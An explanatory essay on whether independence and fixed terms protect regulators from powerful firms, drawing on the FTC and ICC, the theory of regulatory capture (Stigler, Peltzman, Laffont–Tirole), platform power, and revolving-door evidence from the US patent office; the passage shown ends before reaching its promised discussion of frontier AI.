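# Do independence and fixed terms protect regulators from powerful firms? The general case and frontier AI

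## Independent regulators and the argument for them

A regulator is a public body that enforces rules on an industry. Its mandate is the task a legislature gives it by statute, such as keeping medicines safe, banks solvent or railway charges reasonable. Some regulators are offices inside a ministry, and the minister can tell them what to decide. Others are independent commissions, headed by several appointed members whom the government of the day does not direct case by case. Legislatures that choose a commission usually also fix its members' terms and restrict the grounds for dismissing them. The usual reason is that powerful firms, and sometimes consumers, want the mandate relaxed, and officials who fear for their jobs may relax it.

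The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a convenient example because Congress put nearly every feature of an independent regulator into a single section of law. It created the agency in 1914, mainly to prevent "unfair methods of competition" in business.

### The FTC as Congress designed it

Five commissioners head the FTC. The President appoints them with the consent of the Senate, and each serves seven years (U.S. Code, *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*). This is a fixed term, which means that the law sets its length and it does not end when the government changes.

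Staggered terms expire at different dates, so that no single government fills all the seats at once. Congress gave the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, and everyone after them seven years. A person who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, which keeps the dates apart even when commissioners die or resign. No term expires in two of every seven years, so between two and four terms expire during a four-year presidency, depending on where it falls in the cycle. A president who serves eight years can fill all five seats, so staggering slows a change of control but does not prevent it if one party keeps winning elections.

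Party balance partly addresses that. No more than three of the five commissioners may belong to the same party, so even if a president fills four seats, at least two of the five commissioners must come from outside the president's party.

For-cause protection is a rule that a government may dismiss an official only for stated reasons, and not over policy. For the FTC, those reasons are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, US federal law no longer supports most protection of this kind. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, pointed out that the other rules depend heavily on this one, because a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can avoid the party limit by firing everyone from the other party. The FTC could keep working after such firings, since Congress let the remaining commissioners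 use all of its powers. A quorum rule would prevent this by requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, but many commissions have none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Two parts of the present arrangement were added after 1914. Since 1938, a commissioner whose term has expired stays on until a successor takes the seat. The commissioners elected a chair from among themselves until a reorganisation in 1950 gave that choice to the President. The reorganisation also put the chair in charge of hiring staff, distributing work and spending money.

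These rules make up the FTC's formal independence, which is the independence a legislature writes into a regulator's statute. Actual independence is how far a regulator in practice decides without direction from politicians or firms. The two can differ. Congress never gave formal protection from dismissal to the heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, or the Federal Election Commission. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court majority, nonetheless observed that this had generally not prevented them from acting independently in practice.

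### Why Congress chose a commission

This form of regulator reached the federal government in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which was created to regulate the railways. Britain and a number of American states had already developed similar bodies. *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue 2024) describes how rival companies on busy routes, such as New York to Chicago, either fought rate wars or fixed prices together. Rural districts usually had one line, and its owner could charge farmers ruinous rates. Railways also gave lower rates to favoured customers, most notoriously the Standard Oil Company, and charged more per mile for short journeys than for long ones. Many states regulated railways, but in 1886 the Supreme Court barred them from regulating rates on journeys that crossed state lines. The ruling put pressure on Congress, which had been debating railway bills since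 1868.

The House and the Senate had passed competing bills. The House wanted firmer rules enforced through the courts, while the Senate wanted general standards and a commission to administer them. The commission therefore came from the Senate bill, which Hogue describes as generally the weaker of the two, although later writers treat the commission form as the tough option.

Congress's compromise, the *Interstate Commerce Act*, became law on 4 February 1887. It had most of the features Congress would reuse for the FTC: five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and the same three grounds for removal. Terms lasted six years, but President Grover Cleveland's first appointments, as recorded in the trade journal The Railway Age, ranged from six years for Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge, to two for Walter Bragg of Alabama.

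Hogue reads the ICC as the start of an effort to regulate a powerful and complex industry fairly and "with a minimum of political influence". That may describe how things turned out better than what everybody intended in 1887. Congress placed the new commission inside the Department of the Interior and only took it out in 1889. Accounts of why differ. Louis Brownlow, a scholar of public administration, testified in 1951 that the act's author, John Reagan of Texas, distrusted the new President, Benjamin Harrison, because Harrison had been a "railroad lawyer", and so invented the independent commission. *The Original FTC* (Nachmany 2025) confirms that Harrison had represented railways, once before the Supreme Court. The political scientist Robert Cushman wrote in his 1941 history of the commissions that the Secretary of the Interior had repeatedly asked Congress to take the commission out of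 his department. Hogue found no statement of purpose in the legislative history, but Cushman's account seems safer because Brownlow was speaking sixty-two years after the event and was a critic of independent commissions.

The motive is much clearer for the FTC. Supporters in 1914 wanted "a continuous policy" that would not change with each new president, and Cushman found that nobody ever proposed a commission that was not independent. Sotomayor relied on that finding in arguing for the protection. Gorsuch, on the other side of the case, cited it too, so it does not seem to be in dispute.

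### Independent of whom

American lawyers tend to define an independent agency by its relationship with the President. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, defines it as an agency whose principal officers the President may not remove for political reasons. But a regulator also deals with the firms it regulates and with the public, and it can be free of pressure from one of the three while exposed to pressure from another.

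In its first two years, the ICC had some independence from firms but rather little from politicians. Congress barred people from serving on the commission if they worked for a railway or had any financial interest in one, including stock or bonds. Commissioners could not take outside work or hear cases in which they had money at stake. But the Secretary of the Interior had to approve the employees they hired below the rank of secretary to the commission. He also supplied their offices, countersigned their expenses, including the cost of travelling to an investigation, and received their annual report. A Secretary could therefore have slowed an inquiry into a railway without dismissing anyone.

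Later the same commission became a standard example of the reverse. No department supervised it, and critics accused it of serving the railways. Rules that limit political interference do not by themselves stop firms from gaining influence. When Congress set up the FTC, it barred commissioners from holding any other job, but the founding section has no equivalent of the 1887 ban on owning shares in the regulated industry.

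Independence from public opinion is the ability to take decisions that voters or consumers dislike. The Board of General Appraisers, a nine-member customs body that Congress created in 1890, had this independence but little other protection. No voter chose its members, and probably few people had views on the customs value of a shipment. The President, though, could dismiss an appraiser without giving a reason. Congress had listed the familiar three grounds for dismissal, but in 1903 the Supreme Court read them as entitling an appraiser only to notice and a hearing if the President relied on one of them. Nachmany suggests that the Court may have ruled this way because the appraisers, unlike the ICC's commissioners, had no fixed terms.

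The majority in the 2026 case repeated an older complaint that freedom from presidential oversight often brings only "increased subservience" to Congress, which writes regulators' statutes and approves their funding. If that is right, for-cause protection may do more to shift influence over a regulator from the president to Congress than to reduce political influence overall.

### The argument in four premises

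The case for secure tenure as a defence against powerful firms has four premises.

1. The mandate conflicts with what powerful firms, and sometimes consumers, want.
2. They press mainly through elected officials who can punish the regulator.
3. Secure tenure removes that punishment.
4. No other channel of influence undoes the gain.

If all four hold, a regulator whose members have secure tenure will carry out its mandate more faithfully than one whose members do not. For example, a railway in 1890 might give an oil refiner a secret rebate, and the commission might order it to stop. The railway's friends in Congress complain to the President, who tells the commissioners he is displeased. If he can dismiss them at will, they have a reason to drop the matter, and sensible commissioners would have expected this and never issued the order. They have much less to fear from his displeasure if he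 can dismiss them only for neglect or malfeasance.

A person could accept this conclusion about what protection achieves and still think, as the majority did in 2026, that officials who enforce the law should answer to a President who is accountable to the voters.

The argument assumes that the regulator's mandate meets opposition, and for the railways this was mostly true. *Milestone Documents*, from the National Archives, describes the 1887 act as largely a response to decades of public demand for regulation, so a good part of the public was on the commission's side. But the railways' customers were divided. Standard Oil stood to lose its special rates, and merchants who shipped goods on contested routes gained, for a while, from the rate wars that a regulator might calm. The railway companies were divided too, or at least had reason to be, since a railway losing money in a rate war could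 see some use in public control of rates. Where an industry wants the regulation, the regulator has no conflict with it for tenure to protect against.

The argument depends heavily on the word "mainly" in premise 2. Brownlow's story about Harrison illustrates the premise, because the regulated firms were the President's former clients, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other story. Firms can also go to court, or deal directly with the commissioners and their staff. For-cause protection helps only to the extent that firms would otherwise have worked through someone who could dismiss the commissioners.

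The classic argument for protecting regulators' tenure dates from 1935, when the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's protection. The justices reasoned that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that person's will. Political economists have a related idea, credible commitment, in which a promise becomes believable because the person making it gives up the power to break it easily. Both arguments assume that dismissal is the punishment that matters. But FTC commissioners can be reappointed, so a commissioner who hopes for a second term still has something to lose near the end of the first. Sotomayor, defending the protection, granted that the FTC's priorities had plainly shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. Commissioners had for-cause protection under all four. This is evidence that elections influence protected regulators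 in other ways, chiefly through appointments and the choice of chair, but it does not show whether firms got what they wanted from the changes.

The claim that no other channel undoes the gain is the hardest of the four to establish, because it covers every route at once. Sotomayor listed some of the President's other levers, including the choice of chair and the budget process, to show that for-cause protection left him plenty of influence. Her point supports the constitutional argument, but it is a problem for anyone who wants tenure to keep politicians from acting on behalf of firms, since threatening a regulator's budget can achieve some of what threatening dismissal would.

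The early ICC was weak against the railways because it lacked power, not because the President interfered. The commissioners could investigate complaints, demand documents and testimony, and declare a rate unreasonable, but they could not set a rate themselves. If a railway ignored an order, the commission or an injured party had to ask a federal court to enforce it. The commission's findings counted there as evidence, but the railway could try to rebut them, and judges, who were generally hostile to the commission's court-like powers, could decline to act on them. A railway that lost before the commission could therefore disobey and argue the case again before a judge, without any help from the President. The commissioners' six-year terms and protection from dismissal did not fix this. Congress had to give the commission stronger powers, which it did over the following decades.

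## What regulatory capture is and why regulated interests prevail

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US Attorney General, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. The courts had already reduced the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers, and Olney thought the commission could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. He also expected it to adopt the railways' view more as it got older.

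Scholars have often cited this letter as evidence that the railways had captured the first federal commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only a prediction by one observer with a stake in the matter. Establishing capture would require a definition of it and evidence of what the commission did and why.

### Definitions of capture

In *Regulatory Capture*, the economist Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes two definitions from his review. The broad one covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does, while the narrow one covers only regulated monopolies that end up manipulating the agencies meant to control them.

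The broad definition covers a patients' group that persuades a medicines regulator to demand another trial, and even a firm that persuades the regulator of something true, because both affect state intervention. The narrow definition excludes industries with many competing firms and leaves open whether the public has to lose anything.

Carpenter and Moss ask for more. On their definition, regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The movement can occur in the law or in the way an agency applies it. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should therefore:

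1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
2. show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry deliberately worked for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This test is demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to passing it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry into the US market until it was abolished. A Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. Even in the board's case, Carpenter and Moss think the airlines' part in the shift remains hard to prove.

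Other definitions of capture are less strict. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, require a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, but not that the industry intended it. Under their definition, an official who gradually absorbed firms' outlook at weekly meetings may have been captured, even if nobody at the firms planned it.

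Carpenter and Moss accept that the intent requirement will miss some real cases, but argue that false accusations of capture are currently the more common mistake. The requirement seems reasonable for accusing a particular industry. Intent matters less to whether tenure works, because the public goes unprotected when a mandate isn't enforced, whether or not a firm planned it.

The public interest is probably the hardest part of the definition to pin down. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or by the total benefits and costs to everyone affected. Carpenter, writing in the economics publication ProMarket, suggests a third possibility, which is to ask whether policy has departed from the purpose of a statute that Congress passed and the courts upheld. This suits the argument about tenure, because tenure is supposed to protect the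 regulator's mandate. The drawback is that firms may have shaped the statute itself.

### Other reasons a rule may fail

Suppose a regulator requires train companies to inspect their brakes every 1,000 miles, but a few years later hardly any of them do, which saves them money. Capture is one explanation, but there are several others.

The companies may have lobbied against the rule throughout, but under either of the stricter definitions, lobbying is capture only if it succeeds and leaves the public worse off. Wei and colleagues point out that some industry participation is desirable, because firms often have technical knowledge that the regulator lacks.

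Alternatively, the regulator's own engineers may agree with the companies because they have concluded for themselves that the inspections find nothing. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this from what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about.

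The regulator may instead be incompetent and have lost track of which trains were due for inspection. Carpenter and Moss mention mistakes, coincidence and bureaucratic drift as explanations for an industry's gains that do not involve capture. But if the regulator has too few inspectors because the companies persuaded the legislature to cut its budget, its incompetence may result from the companies' capture of the legislature.

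A weak statute is not enough to show capture. If the law provides no penalty for skipping an inspection, even a regulator completely loyal to the public will achieve little. The early ICC's lack of power would count as capture only if the railways had pushed for a weak law and obtained it at the public's expense.

### Sound evidence and strict rules

Now suppose the train companies give the regulator ten years of maintenance records, which show that inspections every 2,000 miles catch as many faults as inspections every 1,000, and the regulator relaxes the rule. The industry has deliberately moved policy towards what it wanted. But if the records are accurate and complete, passengers are as safe as before and the trains are cheaper to run. The public has lost nothing, so this is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. It would count as capture under Dal Bó's broad definition, which is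 a good reason not to use that definition to make accusations.

The answer could change if the companies had left out the records of their oldest trains, and a regulator that depends on the industry for information might never find out. But it may not be possible to get the information without some risk of capture. In Tai's formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, one kind of industry effort both pulls the regulator's preferences towards the industry and produces information that improves regulation. The chance of winning the regulator over gives the industry a reason to produce more of that information.

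Established firms can also want a strict rule because it keeps rivals out. ProMarket (2022) gives the example of Hewlett Packard, which pushed for tighter environmental controls to raise its competitors' costs. Whether such a rule counts as capture depends on what the public gets from it.

For example, suppose an emissions rule prevents $50 million of harm a year and raises prices by a total of $20 million, of which $15 million comes from an unnecessary licensing condition that established firms campaigned for. The public gains $30 million a year but could have gained $45 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, in which special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. If the rule prevented only $10 million of harm, the public would lose $10 million a year. This would be strong capture, in which the public would be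 better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Even then, removing the licensing condition would be better than abolishing the rule, because the public would gain $5 million a year.

Economists have sometimes inferred capture when large firms do well under a rule. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust once they complied. He presumed that the cost of compliance now protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could also have survived because of inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American law. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who warned that almost any regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some.

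A rule can also favour large firms and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established companies can handle the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. This harms competition, but it does not show that drug companies designed the requirement, or that patients would be better off without it.

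Earlier theorists worried mainly about industries acquiring rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that recent alarm has mostly concerned what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. The case for tenure mainly responds to corrosive capture. But Carpenter and Moss suggest that corrosion inside an agency often results from its *increased* independence from the legislature, possibly combined with less fidelity to its statute. If so, independence might remove a check that firms would otherwise have to overcome. They offer this mechanism as plausible and do not measure how often it operates.

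### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

An industry can prevail in a democracy even though its customers have far more votes. The economist Mancur Olson gave the usual explanation in 1965, when he argued that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones.

Suppose five firms want a rule that would cost 10 million households $6 each per year, or $60 million in total. The firms would gain $50 million, or $10 million each, and the remaining $10 million would benefit no one. A $2 million campaign could defeat the proposal. If every household gave 20 cents, each would save $6, thirty times its contribution.

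But a household saves its $6 if the campaign succeeds, whether or not it contributed. Its 20 cents will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so a purely selfish household would let others pay. If most households reason this way, nobody runs the campaign. The firms are also tempted to let others pay, but the problem is much smaller for them because any one firm could spend $2 million on lobbying by itself and still come out $8 million ahead if the rule passed.

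The time it takes to become informed widens the difference. Reading the proposal carefully would take a household more than $6 worth of time, while a firm with $10 million at stake can employ someone to read every draft. Engstrom (2013) calls this "asymmetric stakes".

The example assumes that people consider only their own financial interests. Many also care about causes, and organisations can raise funds from them. Olson's argument predicts that diffuse groups will be underrepresented, but not that they will always lose.

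Job security for commissioners doesn't stop firms from spending money on lawyers and experts who appear at every hearing. If firms do this, a commissioner with perfect job security will still mostly hear from one side.

### Stigler's market for regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler developed this into a theory of regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the state can offer an industry four main things: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that affect substitute or complementary products, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer limits on entry to subsidies, because new entrants can claim a share of a subsidy. In return, firms give politicians campaign contributions, help with fund-raising, jobs for party members, and business for the politicians' own companies,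 such as law firms.

Stigler's best-known claim was that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. In the same passage, which Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reproduces, he allowed that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry. He did not think that every large industry gets what it wants.

Stigler tested the theory on American states' limits on truck size and weight in the 1930s. States where trucks mattered more to farming had looser limits, presumably because farmers wanted large trucks. Trucks competed most with trains on short routes, and states where railways carried freight over shorter distances had tighter limits. He also examined when states began to license occupations such as dentistry and embalming. He expected licensing to come earlier for occupations with more members and a larger share of them in cities, but described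 his results as "not robust".

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. Carpenter points out that states with long freight journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people. States may also have licensed large urban occupations first because the public there had the most to gain. Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without showing it existed.

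Later events also fit the theory poorly. The United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, although Stigler had emphasised how much industries value barriers to entry. It also adopted extensive environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. In the conclusion to the volume they edited, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the more extreme diagnoses of capture.

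Stigler thought that criticising the ICC for serving the railways made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, one would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". A fixed term does part of this, because it guarantees commissioners a salary for several years regardless of whom they please. But it does not determine who gets reappointed or hired afterwards, or change the commission's political support. Stigler made little effort to distinguish legislators from agency officials, so his theory gives no real estimate of what separating them would achieve.

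### Why Peltzman expected a compromise

Peltzman put Stigler's idea into mathematical form in 1976 and added consumers as a second source of political pressure. In his model, an official sets a price to maximise political support, M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and grows as profit grows, because a richer industry has more to give.

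Profit rises as the price increases from the competitive level, at which firms only cover their costs, to the monopoly price. Above that, firms lose so many customers that profit falls.

A small price increase therefore affects support in two ways. Let M₁ be the direct effect on support of a higher price, which is negative, and M₂ the effect of an extra dollar of profit, which is positive. Let π′(p) be the extra profit from a small price increase. At the best price for the official, the two effects cancel out:

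M₁ + M₂ × π′(p) = 0, or equivalently π′(p) = −M₁ / M₂.

The right-hand side of the second equation is positive, so profit must still be rising with price at the level the official chooses. At the monopoly price, profit has stopped rising and π′(p) is zero, so the official must choose a lower price than the industry would like. The price will also be above the competitive level, unless at that level consumers' objections to a higher price outweigh the support that the first dollars of profit would bring.

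For example, suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Profit is (p − 20) × (100 − p), which peaks at $1,600 when the price is $60. Suppose also that the official gains one point of support for each dollar of profit and loses 20 points for each dollar of the price.

Cutting the price from $60 to $59 reduces the industry's profit by only $1, so the official loses one point and gains 20. Each further $1 cut costs the industry more than the last. The cut from $51 to $50 costs it $19, so the official still gains by making it, but the next would cost $21. The official stops at $50, and the industry keeps $1,500, about 94% of its maximum profit. If consumers objected three times as strongly, the price would be $30 and the profit $700. The industry gets the full monopoly price only if consumers do not object at all.

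The model predicts compromise because an industry near its maximum profit loses very little from a small price cut, while consumers notice the whole cut. A regulator that sometimes rules against an industry may therefore still give it most of what it wants.

The $50 price could reflect weak or strong capture, depending on what the industry would charge without regulation. Capture is weak if the industry is a natural monopoly that would otherwise charge $60, because consumers still benefit from regulation. It is strong if competition would otherwise bring the price down to $20, because regulation then leaves consumers worse off.

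Peltzman's model also complicates the case for tenure. Consumers and firms both exert pressure through the official's need for political support, so secure tenure may free a commissioner from both. If she then follows a mandate to keep prices low, the price could fall towards $20. But if firms can still influence her in other ways and consumers cannot, it could rise towards $60. The model does not show which is more likely, because it assumes that the official needs political support, and tenure is meant to remove that need.

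### When consumers side with the firm

Consumers in Peltzman's model always want the regulator to be tougher on price. Whether this holds in practice may depend on who bears the costs of a policy and who receives the benefits. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies in this way and expected each combination to produce a different kind of politics.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
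|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: railways and truckers fight over truck weights | Entrepreneurial politics: factories pay for cleaner air |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: a licensed trade keeps out competitors | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund a national pension |

According to Olson's argument, an industry has the greatest advantage in client politics. Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition that treats client politics as another name for capture, but a policy can benefit a few people at the public's expense even if those people did not bring it about.

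Most safety mandates fall under entrepreneurial politics. The firms that must comply have strong reason to resist, while each person protected gains only a little, so such laws usually need a politician or campaigner who can arouse public interest, often after a scandal. Enforcement continues for years after that interest fades, and secure tenure probably helps most during this period.

But firms can pass the cost of a rule on to many people through higher prices or worse service, and some of those people may blame the regulator. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that large platform companies, such as Uber, Amazon and Google, benefit from this reaction more than older monopolies did. Electricity customers depend on their supplier and generally want the state to restrain it. Uber's customers also depend on Uber, but many feel it rescued them from expensive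 taxis. Politicians may avoid proposing a rule that would annoy these customers, even if the company makes no threats. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power.

They cite surveys from 2018 in support. In an international survey, 74% of respondents trusted technology businesses to do what was right, and no other industry scored above 62%. In an American survey, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, but only 39% wanted the government to do so. These results show goodwill towards the companies at the time, but they don't show that it changed any regulator's decision.

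Uber used its customers more actively. When an American city proposed rules that Uber disliked, the company often added a tab to its app that let riders send the city government an objection by pressing a button. By 2017 its terms also allowed it to use customers' information to tell them about elections and referendums related to its services. This largely solved Olson's problem for riders, because objecting took seconds and Uber paid for the organising. But Uber also decided which question riders were asked and what the message said. A city that received thousands of these messages learned that many riders valued the service, but not what they would have thought of the rule after hearing about its effects on traffic or drivers.

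Other platforms have tried similar methods. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California* describes how Google used its services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news. In 2011 Amazon spent millions of dollars promoting a referendum in California against a law requiring it to collect sales tax, then called off the campaign when legislators agreed to delay the law for a year.

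Capture is harder to define when consumers support the firms being regulated. A city that relaxes its taxi rules because most voters want cheap rides may not have been captured if the public interest is whatever democratic majorities repeatedly choose, but it may have been if the public interest includes the costs to drivers, taxpayers and other road users. Culpepper and Thelen observe that platform companies mostly don't meet the usual test of business power, which is whether firms got their way against public opposition.

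### When consumers support the mandate

According to Culpepper and Thelen, consumers turn against a platform in two situations, the first of which is when they discover that its interests conflict with their own. The European Parliament was drafting a privacy law in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from large technology companies. Companies had lobbied heavily over the law, but the public had paid it little attention. The revelations alarmed internet users and contributed to a considerably stronger law.

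The second is when people start to think as citizens rather than as customers. In Denmark, taxi companies suggested that Uber's prices were low because its drivers evaded tax. The country's largest union then paid for comic videos in which an Uber enthusiast's colleagues and relatives pointed out what tax evasion would do to public services. The videos received more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the political argument. Danes presumably liked cheap rides as much as Americans did, but the campaign had shifted the debate to whether everyone was paying a fair share of tax.

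It also matters where a company's customers vote. Uber's riders mostly live in the cities that regulate it, while Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere. In New York, hotel unions, tenants and affordable-housing advocates joined a $3 million campaign against Airbnb, whose customers could do little to help because they were scattered around the world. Airbnb later took its case against European cities' rules to the European Commission, where it could claim to speak for travellers across the continent.

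Consumers are therefore most likely to support a mandate when they can see the harm it prevents, expect to suffer that harm themselves and have votes where the decision is made. Amazon's treatment of its warehouse workers meets at most the first of these conditions. Culpepper and Thelen doubt that customers will mobilise against it, because harsh working conditions help make their deliveries cheap and fast.

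Even when consumers turn against a company, they may not stay angry for long. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be a more durable check on platforms because they are relatively insulated from consumer pressure. Their best example is India's telecommunications regulator, which in 2015 considered whether Facebook could offer a free but restricted internet service. Facebook spent $45 million on publicity and urged its users to write to the regulator, which accused the company of turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll". The regulator ruled against the service in February 2016.

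The Indian decision shows that a regulator can resist users mobilised by a platform. But Facebook's opponents had also organised a popular campaign, with viral videos and thousands of supporters among technology workers and young professionals. The case does not show whether the regulator would have ruled the same way if only Facebook's users had written to it.

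## How firms gain influence inside an agency

Facebook tried to influence India's regulator through the public. Firms can also influence officials directly, by affecting what they know and whom they meet, hiring them later, paying the fees that fund their agency, or threatening them. The last premise of the case for tenure is that this direct influence does not undo what tenure gains.

### Hiding what the agency has learned

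Legislatures set up regulators partly because they cannot judge an industry's costs and risks themselves. But an agency that knows more than the legislature can withhold information, and a firm may be willing to pay it to do so. Laffont and Tirole (1991) modelled this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* as a three-tier hierarchy of Congress, an agency and a firm.

The firm knows its own costs. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of them. Congress decides how much the firm receives based on what the agency reports. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and claim to have found nothing. Congress cannot tell this apart from an investigation that failed.

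Suppose a water company with sound pipes can supply a region for $80 million a year, while one with leaking pipes needs $100 million. The pipes are underground, so Congress cannot tell which kind of company it has. A company with leaking pipes would close if it received less than $100 million, so Congress pays $100 million unless the agency proves that the pipes are sound. Without that proof, a company with sound pipes makes a profit of $20 million a year.

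If the agency finds the proof, the company would spend up to $20 million to keep it from Congress. The company cannot safely hand over cash, so it has to use indirect favours, such as a well-paid job years later. These cost the company more than they are worth to the officials. If every $4 it spends is worth $1 to them, its largest possible offer is worth $5 million to them. Congress can therefore outbid the company by paying the agency slightly more than $5 million whenever it produces proof. The proof lets Congress pay the company $20 million less, so Congress still saves nearly $15 million overall.

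More generally, let R be what the company gains from concealment, and k what it costs the company to give officials a benefit worth $1. The reward s must satisfy:

s ≥ R / k.

If favours became easier to arrange and k fell from 4 to 2, Congress would have to pay $10 million.

Few legislatures would pay officials rewards of this size. Another response, based on Laffont and Tirole's model, is to reduce how much the firm stands to gain. Congress could reimburse the company's actual spending and let it keep a quarter of any savings below $100 million. A company with sound pipes would then gain $5 million instead of $20 million, and a reward of $1.25 million to officials would be enough. But the company would keep only 25 cents of each dollar it saves, so its managers would have less reason to control costs. Economists call such a contract low-powered, and in the model the threat that an agency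 will protect producers leads to such contracts.

Secure tenure does little to stop officials from hiding proof. The reward works because officials receive it only if they produce proof, whereas a guaranteed salary is the same whether they produce it or hide it. Tenure could help indirectly, because concealment is misconduct and an official with several years left to serve has more to lose if she is caught. But if those years are worth $1 million to her and the chance of discovery is one in ten, her expected loss is $100,000, far less than the company's $5 million offer.

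Laffont and Tirole also disagree with Stigler about who wins. In a longer summary of the working paper, they reject the idea that regulation goes to whichever group will pay the most for it. They conclude that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which in their model is regulation that leaves the firm knowing much more than Congress. The water company benefits from this kind of regulation. Its customers may have just as much money at stake, but they want the proof published, as Congress does.

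The model does not show how often agencies hide what they know. Many agencies also depend on firms for information. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a tactic that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. Because an agency must consider every submission, firms can send it more complicated material than its staff can work through. Groups with little money cannot keep up. In early 2011, the US regulator of derivatives markets was writing new rules after the financial crisis. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months. Most of what the agency heard in person came from the firms that would have to follow the rules.

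### Jobs after government

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. An official who hopes for a job in the industry might go easy on it to please a future employer. But she might also be especially tough, because winning difficult cases shows skill, and firms in trouble with a regulator want to hire skilled people. Economists call the first idea the rent-seeking hypothesis and the second the human-capital hypothesis.

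*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) tests whether examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office favour their future employers. Examiners decide whether inventors receive patents and how much each patent covers. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and advertise that they do. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000, including incentive pay, while a patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000. Letters from the office name both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

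The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners cannot pick out easy applications from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about 1.02 million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to records of where examiners later worked. Examiners who went on to practise patent law had made 7% of the decisions. In their strictest tests, the researchers compared how the same examiner treated the firm that eventually hired her with how she treated other firms, adjusting for differences in the quality of firms' applications.

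The examiners granted between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points more patents to their future employers. The average grant rate was 63%, so this is a large difference. It could still have an innocent explanation, since an examiner might approve a firm's applications and later join it because she honestly thought its work was good. Three further tests make that less likely:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices near the one that did. The difference was about 5 percentage points for firms in the same postal district, as one would expect if examiners were trying to please several possible employers.
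- Leniency varied with the job market. The advantage for future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.

The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Examiners normally make applicants narrow their claims, which adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim. When the applicant was a future employer, the increase was 11 to 14 words smaller. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal, because an examiner may avoid annoying a firm she will soon ask for a job.

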